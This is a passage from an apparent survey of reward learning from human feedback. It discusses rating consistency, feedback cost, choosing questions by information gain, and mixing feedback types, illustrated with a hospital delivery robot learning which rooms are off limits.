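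The researchers showed participants the same hundred clips twice without telling them. People who could only say good or bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. People with the eleven-point scale repeated their exact rating for only 25.2%, but came within two points of it for 77.7%. Someone clicking at random would come within two points about 40% of the time, so the ratings contain information, but each contains much less than the 3.5 bits the scale allows.

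*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary ratings from 0 to 100 with a number that has a more definite meaning, the percentage of its task the robot had completed so far. In the first of two online studies, 20 people estimated progress and another 20 gave ratings while a robot reached, poured and stirred. Everyone made 30 judgements. The progress group took 22 minutes and 3 seconds on average and the rating group took 23 minutes and 10 seconds, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.442). The groups' NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly either.

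The evidence that the two kinds of feedback are equally demanding is fairly weak. It comes from only 40 of the paper's 116 participants, those in the first online study. The recorded durations were about 2.3 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one, and groups of 20 could easily miss a difference of a minute or two.

People agreed more closely on progress estimates than on ratings. In the lobby, each participant steered a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream, then watched a replay that paused ten times for both kinds of judgement. The standard deviation between people averaged 11.6 points for progress and 25.5 for ratings. A result from the second online study may explain the difference. When a robot making tea dropped a cup onto the table instead of placing it carefully, but still finished the job, people put its final progress at 89, compared with 91.5 for a perfect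 run. Their average rating was 62.7, compared with 95.1 for a perfect run.

That consistency is a drawback for teaching norms. A delivery robot that cuts through the isolation room makes excellent progress towards the nurses' station, so its progress estimate would be high despite the violation, which a rating might reflect.

The time feedback takes a teacher depends far more on the length of what she has to watch than on the number of possible answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Each clip was one to two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds. At that pace, the 700 comparisons used to train each simulated robot would take 35 to 58 minutes.

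Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long. Comparing single states was only slightly faster than comparing short clips, and the robot learned much less from it. With longer clips, the robot learned more per clip but less per frame, and the time to judge a clip rose roughly in proportion to its length. The most efficient clip is therefore probably just long enough for the teacher to understand what is going on. In a hospital, that may be longer than two seconds, since she has to recognise which room the robot is in and what it is carrying.

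The best segment length also depends on how reliably people answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found in simulations that comparing longer segments covered more steps but gave information that was harder to use. Under one of its two models of how people form preferences, segment length was moderately related to performance when answers were noisy, but not significantly related when they were noise-free.

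Recent papers still assume opposite things about which level of feedback takes less effort to give. *RoDiF* (2026) says that labelling every action is laborious, so judging whole runs is more practical. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that comparisons of single states can be easy to collect, because the teacher looks at one frame instead of a whole video. Neither paper supports its claim with a measurement, and both claims could be true, since one frame is quicker to judge than a video but a run contains many frames. *RoDiF* avoids labelling each action by treating every step of the preferred run as probably better than the matching step of the other run, the same guess that led to the wrong label for the square outside the isolation room. *SP3O* (2026) notes that researchers who learn from preferences commonly use segments without a theoretical justification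 for choosing them over whole runs.

### Asking about groups of rooms

A robot can ask fewer questions if each one takes more time. In an invented example, a hospital floor has eight rooms, exactly one of which is off limits, and the robot considers each room equally likely. If it starts with "Is it one of these four?" and halves the candidates with every answer, it needs three questions. If it asks about one room at a time, it needs between one and seven, or 4.4 on average.

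With 8 rooms, halving takes 3 questions and asking room by room takes 4.4 on average, so halving saves time only if a question about a group takes less than about 1.5 times as long as a question about one room. With 64 rooms, halving takes 6 questions and asking room by room takes 32.5 on average, so the limit rises to about 5.4 times. Both limits are actually slightly higher, because the last halving question is about a single room.

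Fewer questions also give the teacher fewer chances to make a mistake. If she has a 10% chance of answering each question wrongly, the robot identifies the right room 73% of the time by halving and 65% of the time by going room by room. But questions about groups may be harder to answer, and halving is no longer more accurate if her error rate on them reaches about 14%.

The advantage also depends on few rooms being forbidden. If each of the eight rooms independently has a 10% chance of being off limits, the question "Are all eight acceptable?" carries 0.99 bits of information on average, and a question about one room carries 0.47. If each room has a 50% chance, the answer to the group question is almost certainly no, so it carries only 0.04 bits, while a question about one room carries 1. A robot should therefore ask about groups on an ordinary ward, where most rooms are open to it, and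 about single rooms in a unit with many restrictions.

### Choosing a question by its information and cost

The robot can make this choice with a general rule. For each question q that it could ask, it calculates the expected information gain,

IG(q) = H(w) − Σ P(answer) H(w | answer)

where H(w) is its present uncertainty about the weights in bits, H(w | answer) is the uncertainty that would remain after a given answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. It then asks the question with the highest value of

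IG(q) / c(q)

where c(q) is the cost to the teacher. If c is in seconds, the robot is maximising the information it gets per second of her time.

Suppose a question about a single room on the eight-room floor takes the teacher five seconds and a question about a group of rooms takes eight seconds.

| Candidate rooms left | Halving the group (8 seconds) | One room (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 bits per second | 0.109 bits per second |
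| 4 | 0.125 bits per second | 0.162 bits per second |

The robot halves the group once, then asks about the remaining four rooms one at a time. This takes 19 seconds on average, compared with 22 seconds for going room by room from the start. Halving all the way averages 21 seconds, even if the last halving question takes only five seconds. The robot moves from coarse questions to fine ones without being told to, because single-room questions become more informative as fewer candidates remain.

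This rule assumes that the teacher can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot asks the teacher to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, the answer should rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody could see the difference. The paper criticises a method that chooses the question expected to remove the most possible weights. That method gives its highest possible score even to a choice between two identical runs.

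Expected information gain avoids this if the robot has a realistic model of the teacher, because it is also equal to

H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the teacher's answer, and the second is her own uncertainty about it. With 4.9 against 5.1, both terms are close to 1 bit, so the question gives the robot almost no information. With 2 against 8, the robot is just as unsure of the answer, but she usually knows it, so the question gives the robot nearly a full bit.

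Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people using simulations and 12 people using a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every setting (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

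The paper's robot subtracts each question's cost from its information gain and asks the question with the highest IG(q) − c(q). Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop exactly when this value is negative for every available question. For example, the third comparison between two routes through the hospital carried 0.41 bits on average. If a question costs the equivalent of 0.5 bits and the robot has nothing better to ask, it should stop. Subtraction requires the designer to decide how many seconds of a nurse's time one bit is worth. Dividing information gain by cost avoids that decision but doesn't tell the robot when to stop.

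Feedback can demand more from a teacher than time. In one of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues treated a question as less demanding if its two runs differed mainly in one feature, because they considered such questions easier to interpret. This would suit norm learning. If two deliveries differ only in whether the robot crosses an isolation room, the teacher's choice leaves little doubt about what they objected to.

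### Choosing the type of question

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to the type of feedback. At each turn, the program finds the best available request for each of four types, then picks the one with the highest expected information gain divided by the logarithm of its cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a good-or-bad rating.

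The logarithm understates how much more a demonstration costs than a rating. A demonstration costs four times as much, but the program chooses it once its information gain is more than 1.9 times as high. The result also depends on the units of cost. If the designer divided all four costs by four, a demonstration would need 7.2 times the information gain of a rating, although their relative costs hadn't changed. Dividing the information gain by the cost itself avoids both problems.

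The researchers tested the program on four simulated tasks, with feedback from another program that had access to the true reward. When every type of feedback was assumed to take the same effort, the program being tested usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. With the different effort levels, it asked for more ratings. On average, it learned better than programs that used only one type of feedback and a program that always took three demonstrations before switching to comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, because a second demonstration from there would be almost the same as the first.

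*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that when a robot chooses its comparisons by information gain, collecting demonstrations first is at least as informative as any other order. The robot can then choose comparisons that resolve what the demonstrations left uncertain.

The costs in *INQUIRE* are examples, and they don't fit well with the workload study by three of the same researchers. Koppol and colleagues' participants found demonstrations among the least demanding types of feedback, but *INQUIRE* assigns them the highest cost. A demonstration could be easy but slow, and steering a simulated lander with four keys is surely easier than guiding a real robot arm. Still, a robot designed to save a nurse's time may request different feedback than one designed to reduce her mental effort, so the designer has to decide which matters on the ward.

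A robot with many tasks ahead should also consider the effort an answer will save later. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) studies a robot that, for each task in a sequence, can ask about the person's preference, ask for a demonstration of a skill, do the task itself, or leave it to the person. The paper's information-gain baseline adds up how much an answer would reduce uncertainty over all the remaining tasks. By that measure, a question about isolation rooms in general is worth more at the start of a week of deliveries than before the last delivery.

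### From regions to single actions

Together, these results suggest a procedure for learning norms with less work from the teacher.

1. Before the robot moves, it asks about groups of rooms on the floor plan. It splits a group only if the teacher says that something in it is off limits.
2. If a forbidden room would be useful to enter, the robot asks whether there are exceptions, such as part of the room, a time of day or a type of cargo.
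3. The robot plans its routes and looks for steps where the weights that still fit the teacher's answers disagree about what to do. It asks about those steps before taking them.
4. It stops asking when the best remaining question isn't worth its cost. It then avoids any step that might still be a serious violation.

Suppose that each of the eight rooms has 25 squares in five rows, and that the robot may still use some rows nearest the door of the forbidden room. The number of permitted rows is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The robot finds the room with three questions and the boundary with 2.4 more on average, so it learns the status of all 200 squares from five or six answers. This works only because the robot knows the boundary runs along a row. If any square could be an exception, it would have to ask about many more of them.

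The third step matters because information about the reward isn't always useful. The robot may be very unsure about a storeroom on another floor, but if no delivery goes near it, learning more about it won't change what the robot does. Christiano and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained several reward models on the same comparisons and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this made the results worse. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information instead, which is how much better the robot would behave if it knew the answer.

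Questions about single steps come up while the robot is working, so their timing also affects the teacher. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the cost of interrupting is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when

H(g) > C(t) log n

where H(g) is its uncertainty about the person's goal, C(t) is the cost at time t since the last question, and n is the number of plausible goals.

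In the eight-room case, suppose C falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over a minute and n stays at 8. The robot asks its first question at once. The answer leaves 2 of its 3 bits of uncertainty, so it waits 13 seconds before the next question. After the second answer it has 1 bit left, and it waits 47 seconds. Waiting this way is considerate if the robot is only planning tomorrow's route. If it is already at the door, it should stay outside until it has an answer.

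### Mixing types of feedback

Regions and single steps call for different types of feedback, so a robot that follows this procedure has to combine them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six types in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six are ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give the average reward of a group of similar moments) and comparisons between two such groups. Programs that knew the true reward generated 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type.

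Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better for a simulated swimmer. Descriptions also worked well when the researchers added noise. This is encouraging for region-level feedback, because a description covers a set of states. The results may also show that feedback is more useful when it covers similar moments, as in a group, than when it covers consecutive ones, as in a segment. The data consisted of 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, so if the 10,000 groups divided up the same data, each contained about 50 moments, roughly as many as a segment. A judgement on one type of room would then have the same advantage over a judgement on ten seconds of driving.

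But the researchers acknowledge that real descriptions would be hard to collect. An algorithm formed the groups from raw positions, speeds and actions, and a person might not recognise what the members of a group had in common. The study also offers no evidence that the amounts of feedback it used would be practical. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take someone 8 to 14 hours.

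Combining all six types of feedback did not reliably help. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain ones. The combination matched the best single type for one simulated runner, but for a walking robot it did no better than the average single type, despite using six times as much feedback. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types would work better than all six.

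*MAVRL* instead fits a single reward model to simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. In the table, 0 is the score of a robot that acts at random and 100 is roughly the score of one trained on the true reward. Each score is an average over ten runs.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
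| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
| Swinging a two-part pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

The combination did best on the three grids, and maps of the learned rewards help explain why. The robot learned from demonstrations to be confident about the squares along the demonstrated route, but it learned little about the rest. It learned the goal from ratings, and it learned from stops which places to avoid but not where to go instead. A robot learning norms needs all of this information.

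The comparison in the table isn't quite fair, since a robot with all four types also had more feedback in total. So the researchers ran a second test in which every robot got the same number of pieces of feedback. In the pendulum, pole and lander tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single type. On the grids, a robot often did better with a single informative type than with a little of each type, and the best combinations were pairs. A teacher with ten minutes may therefore do better to give two types of feedback than four.

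But equal numbers of pieces don't mean equal effort. On each grid, the robot that learned from demonstrations had just one, while the robot that learned from comparisons had 64. Using the effort values assumed in *INQUIRE*, the demonstration takes 20 units of effort and the comparisons take 640. The single demonstration still led to better results on two of the three grids. On the grid with the trap, the comparisons were worth the extra work.

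Relying on one demonstration is risky because the model treats each step as a separate piece of evidence. When the researchers made the model assume that the demonstrator was more reliable than she was, a robot with only the demonstration kept 19% of its score on the cliff grid and 10% on the sparse one. A robot with all four types of feedback kept 38% and 50%. Similar mistakes about the comparisons, ratings or stops lowered that robot's score by no more than a tenth. A robot that starts from one demonstrated delivery should therefore use some of its questions to check that delivery, particularly at any door the demonstrator may have entered only because the corridor was blocked.
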